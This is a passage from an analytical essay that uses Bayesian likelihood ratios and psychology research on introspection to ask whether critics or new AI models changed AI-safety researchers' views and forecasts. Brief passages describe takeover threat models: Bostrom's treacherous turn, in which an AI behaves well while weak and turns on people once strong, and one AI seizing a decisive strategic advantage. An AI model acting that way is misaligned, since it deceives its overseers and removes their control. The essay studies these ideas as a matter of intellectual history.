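Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two explanations and $E$ is the evidence. The rival explanation has to be specific. In their example, the police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. Nobody can say how probable the glove would be if the suspect were merely "not guilty". For the same reason, nobody can test "criticism caused the revision" against "criticism did not cause it", so the observer has to name something else that might have caused it.

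Fairfield and Charman express the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. Another scholar had illustrated a smoking gun with a ratio of 4, which is only about 6 decibels.

They admit that the method's probabilities are partly arbitrary when the evidence consists of documents and interviews. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, thinks their work is useful even to people who never write down a number, because it clarifies the reasoning that process tracing already relies on. The numbers below are invented to show which assumptions the conclusion depends on most.

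### A month after the release, ten years after the criticism

A critic objects to a group's position in March 2013. A company releases a new model in February 2023, and the group revises its position in March 2023 in the direction the critic wanted. An observer who knows only these dates will probably credit the model for the change.

Suppose the release alone caused the revision. Groups that react to a release tend to react soon, so the observer gives a 30% chance that the revision would come within a month. Now suppose instead that the criticism alone caused it, by working its way slowly through the group, and that the release played no part. The observer thinks the revision could then have come in any of the 200 months after the criticism, all equally likely, so the chance of its coming in that particular month is 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is

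$$\frac{0.30}{0.005}=60,$$

or about 18 decibels. If the observer thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 60 to 1 for the release.

Other reasonable numbers lead to the same conclusion. If groups react to releases more slowly, with a 10% chance of a revision in the first month, the ratio falls to 20. If criticisms have most of their effect in the first few years, the chance of a revision in any one month ten years later might be only 0.1%, and the ratio rises to 300. So the dates are good evidence against the criticism alone having caused the revision.

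There is a third explanation. Perhaps the group had ignored the critic for ten years, and the release led its members to go back to the argument and find that it was right. The criticism then persuaded them, but it needed a development to be heard. Going back to an old argument takes a little longer than reacting to a model, so the observer gives a 20% chance that the revision would come within a month. The ratio between "the release alone" and "the criticism, once the release got it a hearing" is

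$$\frac{0.30}{0.20}=1.5,$$

which is less than 2 decibels. Fairfield and Charman advise starting the calculation again whenever a new explanation turns up. With all three equally likely at the start, the dates leave the release alone at 59%, the two together at 40% and the criticism alone at 1%. The observer has learned almost nothing about whether the critic mattered.

To separate the first two, the observer needs evidence other than dates. For example, the group's announcement might follow the critic's reasoning step by step, in a form that the new model alone would be unlikely to prompt. Suppose this is 60% likely if the criticism persuaded the group and 10% likely if it didn't. That gives a ratio of 6 in favour of the criticism, which outweighs the ratio of 1.5 against it from the dates and leaves odds of 4 to 1 that the critic had a part.

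### What blurs the dates

Timing is even weaker evidence when developments are frequent. In the worked example, the observer considered only one release. If notable releases come about once a month, nearly every revision will fall within a month of one, whatever caused it, so an observer who credits the nearest release will do so even when something else caused the revision.

The recorded date of a revision may also be wrong, because people often change their minds long before they publish. If a researcher gives up a claim in 2017 and says so in a 2020 essay, a 2019 model release will seem to have come before the change. This makes it hard for an outsider to say when an organisation such as MIRI changed its view, if it did. A model can also affect people's views before its public release, because some people have early access and others revise in anticipation. An observer who goes by the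 release date would conclude that the model came too late to matter.

People can be slow to absorb developments as well as arguments. Bengio attributed the sudden worry about AI to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but OpenAI had published GPT-3 two and a half years before ChatGPT. Someone who finally absorbs GPT-3 in 2022, after many conversations about it, might seem to be responding to whatever came out that week.

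The hardest problem is replacement, in which a field's average view changes because its membership does. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens in a part of the life sciences after a leading researcher dies early. The researcher's collaborators publish less in the area, while outsiders move in and publish more. Someone who looked only at the papers might think the established researchers had changed their minds. In AI safety, most of the original proponents are still alive and still arguing their case, and newcomers have joined them, so the old view survives beside the new one. An observer can detect replacement by following the same people over time, but few records allow it.

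Who counts as part of the field can also change. One reader of an essay on the changing arguments for AI risk remarked that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may count as part of the AI safety community now, when they did not in 2010, without having changed their own minds or anyone else's.

### The move away from discontinuity, 2014 to 2019

Adamczewski (2019) wrote that essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He finds three features in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a focus on aligning AI with human values, the assumption of a *discontinuity* (a sudden jump in AI capability), and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

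The assumption matters because several parts of the argument depend on it:

- *Decisive strategic advantage.* One AI system can take control of the world only if it is far more powerful than all the others, and gradual progress makes such a lead unlikely.
- *No trial and error.* If AI improves gradually, people have time to deploy weaker systems, see small accidents and correct the faults.
- *The treacherous turn.* Bostrom warned of an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. With gradual progress, weaker systems would presumably try this first and fail, and people would notice.

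By 2019, Adamczewski writes, arguments that drop some of these features had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace kept the worry about alignment but not the jump. On their account, misaligned systems spread through the economy, and human values gradually lose their influence over the future. That danger comes from the gap between AI and people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the leading AI and the next one. Other writers worried instead about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. He notes that the newer arguments were generally worked out in less detail than Bostrom's.

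Ngo published *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* in January 2019, and his list of shifts included growing acceptance of a slow takeoff. He and Adamczewski noticed this shift within a few months of each other, but their accounts may not be independent. Adamczewski thanks Ngo for help with his essay and credits many of its ideas to Garfinkel, and both writers thank Shah. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant and a newspaper that report the same story. The informant may have read the newspaper, so the second source adds less evidence than it seems to.

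Suppose each writer has an 80% chance of reporting the shift if it happened and a 10% chance if it didn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that the shift happened by 8, so two multiply them by 64. But suppose the second writer has discussed it with the first, so that after the first report, the chance of a second is 90% if the shift happened and 50% if it didn't. The second report then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the two together multiply them by about 14.

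The record of earlier positions is also weak, because it consists largely of one book. Some readers dispute that *Superintelligence* relied on a jump. One remembered it as arguing only that progress would be extremely fast once machines could do everything people can. Another replied that Bostrom gave a single chapter to worlds with several competing powers and assumed elsewhere that one project pulls ahead. Even people who based their case on a jump may always have thought it less than 50% likely and prepared for it because it would be so bad, so some of them may have had no confident prediction to give up.

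The old and new concerns also don't divide neatly by whether they assume a sudden jump in AI capability. Some early work was about how an AI could keep its values stable while modifying itself, a problem that doesn't depend on such a jump. Some newer work is about arms races, which people enter because they expect a sudden gain in capability to reward whoever gets there first.

Positions probably did change. In the discussion under *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a participant who thought the shifts gave no reason to doubt the field nevertheless agreed that they were real and more than a change of emphasis. It would have been easier for this person to deny that, so the concession is some evidence. But it is one person's opinion about a whole field, and nobody in the discussion counted who believed what in 2014.

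### Which causes are left?

The large language models did not start this move. GPT-3 came out 16 months after Ngo's list, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came later still. Even GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor, appeared only in February 2019. Anticipation of these models doesn't explain the move either, because anyone who foresaw something like GPT-3 in 2018 was relying on an argument or on earlier evidence. Later models may have spread or strengthened the gradual view, but they cannot explain why people were already describing the change in 2019. The hoop test works very well here because the gap is well over a year.

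Hanson's objections go back furthest. He argued publicly with Yudkowsky about sudden jumps in 2008, six years before *Superintelligence*, and repeated the objection when he reviewed the book. As in the worked example, if his argument was enough on its own, it is unclear why the shift became visible only a decade later. Perhaps few people cared about the original position until Bostrom's book made it famous, and only then paid attention to the objection. In that case the criticism did need help to be heard, but from a book rather than an event in AI.

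Christiano's argument fits the dates better. He argued for a gradual takeoff in an essay in February 2018, a year before the lists of shifts appeared. According to a reader's summary of his model, big jumps are possible when only a few people work on a problem, but when many do, they quickly use up the easy improvements and progress becomes smooth. The reader objected that the model's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field, since small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed. Grace's project, AI Impacts, added evidence from outside AI by searching the history of technology for sudden jumps. If this work changed anyone's mind, it would be an unusually clear case of criticism changing a position, because its evidence did not come from new AI systems.

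So the arguments appeared early enough to have influenced the change, and the new position consists largely of what Christiano and Grace were saying. But a view can have prominent advocates without having won anyone over. Evidence that it had would be a named person who in 2014 expected a sudden jump, read one of these arguments and stopped expecting it, and Ngo's list includes no such person.

Deep learning's successes between 2014 and 2019 also came early enough to have changed positions. But they came so steadily that any revision in those years would have closely followed one, so timing can't show whether the successes or the critics' arguments caused it. A bigger problem is that the successes didn't all clearly support gradual progress. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed earlier programs within days. Yudkowsky took it as evidence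 for his side of the dispute with Hanson, that AI could advance in sudden jumps. It therefore can't have pushed the field towards expecting gradual progress without some argument about how to interpret it.

The participant in Ngo's discussion who credited successes at narrow tasks did offer such an argument, which was that taking over the world might need only 5 components instead of 500, so engineers could build them all without a self-improving AI. That argument explains the reduced interest in self-improvement better than it explains the move away from discontinuity, because if a system needs only 5 components, a team that has 4 would make a very large jump by inventing the last one.

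The remaining possible explanation is that people with different views joined the field. This would explain how a view spread, but not why the newcomers held it. A student who read Hanson in 2015, agreed with him and joined the field in 2017 was responding to criticism, even though no existing member changed their mind. Another student might have reached the same view by training neural networks for years and watching them improve gradually.

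Most likely, critics supplied the reasons, newcomers did much to spread them, and deep learning made a gradual path easier to picture. The dates support only part of this account, because they rule out GPT-3 and its successors as causes but fit almost any division of credit among critics, newcomers and deep learning.

### Is it a warning sign when the reasons change?

If the move was real, the field dropped a premise but still regarded AI as a grave danger. This pattern first alarmed Ngo. In the published version of his essay, he still calls it "a warning sign for motivated cognition", especially when the beliefs matter socially to the people who hold them, but he treats it as only weak evidence against the arguments.

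The early member who replied that the supposedly new arguments were old made a claim about dates. This participant mentioned Yudkowsky's worry about flawed human values, and also recalled that some early members had wanted a single power to control advanced AI both because they feared that competition would end badly and because they expected one system to race ahead. If this is right, these people did not invent new reasons after the old ones failed.

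The reply is a stronger defense of those individuals than of the field. Old documents can show that someone had an argument in mind early on, but not how much of that person's confidence rested on it, or whether that confidence should have fallen when the sudden jump began to look doubtful.

Ngo and another participant then disagreed about how much the shifts should count against the field. The participant argued that even in an important field, some members would change their minds and some newcomers would disagree, so the shifts count as evidence only if there were more of them than one would expect. Ngo answered that he had found more shifts than he had thought there were. This had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", which slightly lowered his confidence that AI safety was important.

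Likelihood ratios show where the participant and Ngo differ. The participant is asking how probable these shifts would be if the field were important and if it were not. If the answers were 50% and 60%, the ratio would be 1.2, or 0.8 decibels. Fairfield and Charman cite a rule of thumb that people cannot reliably judge a difference that small. Ngo is describing his own starting point. He had thought the original arguments nearly perfect and was right to lower that opinion when he learned otherwise, but someone who had never thought so would have little to revise.

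The essay also includes an analogy that Ngo credits to the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have given several different reasons to worry about them. Some would seem silly now, but the general concern would still have been justified. The analogy shows that varied reasons need not be a bad sign. It helps less with Ngo's worry, which was about reasons replacing one another.

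He later changed his mind about the premise and added a note to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* saying that he now sees most of the arguments he had separated as facets of a single one, which he calls the "second species" argument. If so, the field had fewer distinct reasons than he thought in 2019, and there was less of a pattern to explain.

### How hindsight picks out a vindicated critic

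After a field changes its view, people tend to look back for whoever said so first. Suppose that 200 people have criticised the early case for AI risk on various grounds, and that each has a 2% chance of having made, by luck alone, an objection that resembles some later revision. The chance that none of them did is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one did is therefore

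$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 0.98.$$

On average, four of the 200 critics will seem to have predicted the revision, even if none of them had any special insight or influence. An observer who starts from the revision and searches backwards is therefore almost certain to find at least one.

An observer might name one critic in advance. If that critic has real insight, the chance of matching the later revision might be 50%, against 2% by luck, so a match is 25 times as likely if the critic has insight. An observer who searches backwards through 200 critics finds a match about 98% of the time if everyone is guessing and about 99% of the time if one of them has insight, so finding one is almost no evidence of insight. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when the observer chose the critic before the revision.

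The calculation assumes that the critics are independent. If the 200 critics are repeating only 20 separate objections, the chance of at least one lucky match falls to about 33%. That is a reason to count objections rather than people, and each critic's misses as well as the match that made them famous.

Hanson's objection is better evidence of insight than an obscure critic's would be. Yudkowsky was debating him by name in 2008, before anyone knew which way opinion would move, so nobody had to search the archives for him afterwards. But an early and accurate objection can still have had no effect on the people who later came to agree with it. Opinion about sudden jumps may also change again, and people looking back would then credit a different critic.

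## Can people say correctly why they changed their minds?

Dates alone can't settle what moved the field away from discontinuity. An observer can also ask people why they changed their minds, and many have explained this in essays, interviews and forum posts. These explanations help only if people know the causes of their own beliefs and report them honestly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people know these causes, with mixed results.

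### Causes that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson, the best-known sceptics, argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They claimed that people asked for a reason report a cause that seems plausible.

In one experiment, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

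Few people would think of position as a reason to prefer a stocking, so we can learn little about arguments from this experiment. Another experiment is more relevant. The researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, students who had memorised them were twice as likely to give the intended answer (here, Tide), at 20% rather than 10%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Similarly, a researcher could remember a critic's essay well and still not connect it with a view they adopted a year later.

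Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Before swinging the cord, Maier gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

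When a change of mind has two possible causes, people can credit the wrong one. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report the real cause accurately when it is noticeable and seems like the sort of thing that would have that effect. GPT-4 was very noticeable and is an obvious reason to worry more about AI, so someone who became worried in 2023 would probably mention it whether or not it was the cause. A comment they read in a forum thread in 2019 is much easier to overlook. If the theory is right, self-reports will tend to overstate the effect of AI developments and understate the effect of criticism.

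People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. The researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Someone might likewise credit a well-known essay with changing their mind because it seems like the kind of essay that would.

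Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. The students who named Tide because of their mothers may have been partly right, since the word pairs only made that answer more likely. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accept that their studies can't show that people are never accurate.

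### Forgetting the earlier belief

People cannot explain a change of mind they have not noticed. In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who feel they chose to write such an essay tend to move towards the position they defended, as these students did. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. Students in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

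To test the effect of arguments, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high-school students in a 1973 study on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, they put students in groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student who secretly worked for them and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, warning that they would check. On average, the converted students remembered having opposed busing all along. No student said that the discussion had changed their position, and most said that it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

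The arguments caused the change, since the students' opinions had changed a lot within two weeks and the control group remembered its opinions well. But an observer who interviewed the converted students would have concluded that criticism had no effect on them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure the influence of criticism by asking people.

Wolfe and Williams (2018, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*) measured how much of a change in their own beliefs people remember. They recruited 128 psychology students with clear views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, who had rated their belief on a nine-point scale early in the semester. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, rated the belief again, and tried to recall the original rating. They rescored the answers so that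 1 meant holding the original view most firmly and 5 meant being unsure.

Students who read an article against their own view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02, but they remembered starting at 3.58. They remembered only about a quarter of the change, 0.44 points out of 1.79. The result was almost the same in a second experiment with 117 students, who moved from 2.18 to 3.92 and remembered starting at 3.48. How well students understood the article made no difference to how well they remembered their old view.

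The study used a topic that most students knew little about and had no great stake in, so that some of them would change their minds. Researchers who have defended a position in print may remember it better and can look it up. But the students were recalling a number from two or three months before, while people in AI safety often describe changes that took years.

Wolfe and Williams discuss a 1989 proposal by the psychologist Michael Ross that people work out their old view by starting from their present one and asking whether it is likely to have changed. Most assume it hasn't. A community that admires changing one's mind might teach its members to assume the opposite, and they would then remember bigger changes than they went through. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers.

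*Hindsight bias* is a related error, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how strongly they had expected it. Suppose that in 2019 a researcher thought it 20% likely that a language model would write useful computer programs by 2023, and now remembers having thought it 50% likely. The researcher will underestimate how surprising the new models were, and so how much there was to learn from them. This error leads people to understate the influence of new developments, whereas the one that Nisbett and Wilson describe leads them to overstate it. An observer therefore can't correct for both by adjusting every self-report in the same direction.

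### How much people do know

Other psychologists soon objected to Nisbett and Wilson's statistics and complained that they had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The strongest recent challenge comes from experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), who recruited 300 people for each of three studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to the choices.

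A correlation of 1 would mean the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the actual ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in a third study, of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These guesses correlated less strongly with the weights than the participants' own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People seem to know something about their choices that a stranger cannot infer from seeing them.

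These were easy conditions for self-knowledge. The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, the features were listed in front of them, and they gave their reports in the same session. Someone explaining why they now expect AI sooner than they did in 2015 has none of these advantages. Nobody has listed the possible causes for them, and they may not think of the argument that mattered.

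A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It claims that people can learn about their process of deciding through introspection, and that sceptics fault introspection for not identifying what caused that process. This may defend introspection in general, but it doesn't help an observer assign credit, because that requires knowing the causes.

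*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson thought people know what they feel and are attending to, and are often wrong only about why. According to the same article, people are especially likely to be wrong about a cause when the influence was subtle, surprising or a long time ago. A gradual shift in colleagues' opinions is subtle, and a ten-year-old essay is distant in time, while a model that came out last month is neither. So an observer can be fairly confident in a researcher's report that they now expect gradual progress and find Christiano's argument convincing, but should be less confident in their report that the argument changed their mind.

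### What people gain by their answers

Even people who know what changed their minds may have reasons to name a different cause. Someone who credits GPT-4 implies that their earlier view was sensible given what people knew at the time, while someone who credits a critic concedes that the view was already mistaken and that somebody else saw this first. Crediting a model also avoids the question of what else the critic was right about. If the critic is a rival for funding or public attention, it denies them recognition as well.

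Other incentives encourage people to credit critics. In a community that respects people who respond to arguments, a public concession shows open-mindedness and may earn the writer more respect than the original view did. Conceding is easiest when the critic is a friend or the point is minor, so a writer might thank a colleague for a helpful comment and not mention an opponent's essay that had more influence. An organisation might thank its critics to look responsive, then do what it had already planned.

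A person can also take in an argument without knowing whose it was. They may have heard it at lunch from someone who had read a summary of the original essay. An observer who finds no mention of a critic then has to decide how much that silence means. Suppose that, before reading an author's explanation, the observer thinks it 50% likely that a certain critic influenced the author. Let $p$ be the chance that an author who has been influenced by a critic names that critic, and assume that other authors never do. If the explanation doesn't mention the critic, the chance of influence becomes

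$$\frac{0.5\,(1-p)}{0.5\,(1-p)+0.5}=\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

An observer might start with a 50% chance that a critic influenced an author. If authors name their influences 90% of the time, an author's silence about the critic lowers that chance to about 9%. If they do so only 20% of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 44%. Journals expect authors to cite their sources, but people are much less strict about this in forum posts and interviews. Much of the debate about AI safety takes place in these, so silence there is weak evidence that a critic had no influence.

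### Which reports deserve weight

Explanations written when the change happened deserve more weight than later ones, since people forget both what they used to think and what affected them. Specific explanations also deserve more weight. "I underestimated progress on this test" can be checked against an old forecast, while "AI has moved quickly" would fit almost any change. People are also more believable when their explanation makes them look worse or gives credit to a rival, because they had a reason to leave it out.

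An observer can also check whether a well-informed stranger would have guessed the same explanation, as the comparison by Morris and colleagues suggests. If so, the person's own report adds little to what the observer already knew.

### Two forecasters and their reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland are two of the authors of AI 2027. In early 2026 they published a history of their forecasts for artificial general intelligence, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives each man's median forecast, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, often with a reason for the change. Here are Lifland's entries up to April 2025, when AI 2027 came out:

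| Date | Median | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | He thought that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about a 2022 post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra |
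| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets; at least partly spending time around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of a forecasting model gave earlier dates than he had expected, and AI did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model put the superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028; he adjusted for its possible flaws and added a year for AGI |

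His median moved 29 years earlier, and he no longer remembers exactly what accounted for 15 of those years. He forecasts professionally, was trying to give a full account, and was looking back only about two years. Other people's confident explanations of changes from 2015 are unlikely to be more reliable.

The July 2022 entry is the best evidence in the table. The history quotes what Lifland wrote at the time. He named two tests and admitted a bad miss, though he softened the admission a little by saying that "the crowd" missed too. Test results, which are a kind of AI development, clearly played a large part in that change.

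His guess about January 2024 is much weaker evidence. A stranger who knew only that a forecaster had become more worried between 2022 and 2024 would also have guessed GPT-4, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect the same guess from someone who had forgotten the real cause. His reason for mid-2024 is more credible, although he only thinks it was part of the cause. A stranger would be less likely to guess it, and it is a little embarrassing for him because in 2021 he had discounted the views of people with early forecasts as biased. It doesn't fit neatly under either criticism or development, since those people may have given him good arguments, or he may have drifted towards the opinions around him.

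Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, and then to 2030 by November 2020. The history gives no reason for either change. The two 2020 figures measure different things. Lifland inferred the 2050 figure from Kokotajlo's 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while 2030 was the year by which Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a "point of no return". That point could come before AGI, so some of the second 20-year change may reflect the different question rather than GPT-3, which came out between the two entries. The history is also inconsistent about when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, with one entry quoting him as saying early 2022 and another putting it in late 2022.

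In February 2025 he moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and explained why at the time. He wrote that the main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. It estimates when AI will do about as well as it can on a benchmark, then adds time for the differences between the benchmark and real work. He added in brackets that he probably found it convincing because his intuitions "have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning signs in late 2024 that training larger models was bringing smaller gains.

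On this account, the argument changed his forecast and the slowdown made him receptive to it. If he is right, the argument alone might have left his forecast at 2027, and the slowdown alone might have made him uneasy without giving him a new date. He names the argument, its authors and the event, but crediting two colleagues is easy. The remark in brackets is a theory about his own mind, of a kind that people often get wrong, so "probably" is appropriate. Still, he had some reason not to make the remark, because it suggests that he accepted the argument partly for reasons other than its quality.

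The modelling work seems to have moved the two men's forecasts in opposite directions. Early versions of the model moved Lifland's date earlier in December 2024, and the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which became one version of the model, moved Kokotajlo's later in February 2025. The gap between their medians shrank from eight years in mid-2024 to three years by April 2025. Their forecasts would converge if the same argument persuaded them both, but also if they influenced each other as colleagues ordinarily do. Both men gave reasons that support the first explanation, but they were building a forecast together on that argument and so had an interest in crediting it.

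### Ajeya Cotra's update

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defines this in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, which she measures as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the report's method and expected AI sooner, as he argued in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*.

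Eight months later, Cotra moved in Yudkowsky's direction. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported her new median the day she published it. An observer who knew only the dates and the direction of the change might conclude that Yudkowsky had persuaded her.

Cotra's reasons do not fit the story that Yudkowsky's essay persuaded her. A machine-written abstract of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives three main reasons: she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative AI, she thought that training AI systems on short tasks might be enough to produce it, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. According to the abstract, her new forecast was still based on biological anchors, the method Yudkowsky had rejected. If his essay had persuaded her, she would probably have abandoned that method or relied on it much less. A reader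 of Astral Codex Ten counted about five changes to the model that bring her forecast forward, and noted that none of them simply raises the figure for progress in algorithms.

Of her three main reasons, the surprising progress is a new AI development. The idea about short tasks is an argument, which she may have worked out herself or heard from someone else. The lower bar changes what she is forecasting, so the date moves earlier even if she expects AI to progress no faster. Crediting either critics or new models with all ten years would therefore be a mistake.

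Some of the ten-year change in Cotra's forecast may also be noise. She wrote that her earlier probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot", and that on another day, or with a different framing, she would have given noticeably different numbers. This admission is credible because she made it at the time and it weakens her own forecast.

She also observed that very short timelines had become much more common in parts of the machine-learning community and on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. His view could have reached her through dozens of people who shared it, and she might not have thought of it as his. Her stated reasons make it unlikely that his case against her method convinced her, but he may still have affected how early a date she was willing to consider.

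### Why an interpretability team changed direction

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the calculations that produce it. In December 2025, Nanda reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models over the previous year. It would now choose problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, and measure its progress on test tasks.

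Nanda had been explaining this change for months. In July 2025, he said in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised his reasons as technical and practical barriers too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. The day after publishing the December post, Nanda told an audience in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that certain case studies had strongly influenced his thinking.

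Critics had doubted the ambitious goal well before this. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long post against the usual arguments that interpretability would make AI safe. He and Nanda both ended up sceptical about how much interpretability could deliver, but Cotra's case shows that such agreement is not enough to conclude that a critic changed someone's mind. After years of disappointing results from trying to reverse-engineer models, a researcher can reach the same conclusion without reading any critic.

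Nanda attributes the change to the team's own experience and a shortage of time. The team's negative results, like Anthropic's laboratory trial, are a cause that is neither criticism nor an outside development, because the team ran the experiments itself. The shortage of time comes partly from outside developments, since AI has advanced faster than the methods for understanding it.

Nanda made his statements while he was changing his mind, and they went against his interests. He helped found the field, which had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds on hopes he had once shared, so he probably believed it when he said that the most ambitious version had failed. This is much stronger evidence that he changed his mind than of why he did. Once he had decided to announce the change, it was easier to say that the research hadn't worked than that critics had been right two years earlier.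 He would have had a reason to give the first explanation even if the second were also true.

His account is still the best available evidence about the cause, and it is more specific than a stranger's guess. Given his account, the team's own results are the most likely main cause, but critics may have helped the team recognise those results as failures. An internal plan from 2023 or 2024 could settle whether they did, if it lists Segerie's objections and the results that would show he was right.

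## How much did critics move the AI 2027 forecast?

We have only Nanda's word for why his team changed direction, because nobody can rerun the team's history without its critics. The critics' effect on the AI 2027 forecast is easier to check. The code behind the forecast's dates is public, critics found mistakes in it, and anyone can run the model with and without a mistake.

### The model of April 2025

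AI 2027, released in April 2025 with several research supplements, is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In one supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

Their simpler method extends a trend that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had reported a few weeks earlier. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about twice as fast since 2024. The method starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.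 Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of work, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the authors' central estimate the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If every later doubling takes as long, growth is exponential, and the 16.3 doublings between 15 minutes and 10 working years take 73 months. But the authors gave a 45% weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

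$$4.5\,(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1})=45\,(1-0.9^{\,n})\ \text{months},$$

which comes to 37 months for the same distance. The total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings there are, so at that point the horizon becomes infinite.

The model then brings the date forward, on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. It multiplies the pace of software progress by a factor that starts at 1.1 and, in Lifland's central estimate, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

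The second method is the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that had persuaded Kokotajlo in February 2025. The benchmark is RE-Bench, on which AI has to match top experts. The gaps include working across large codebases.

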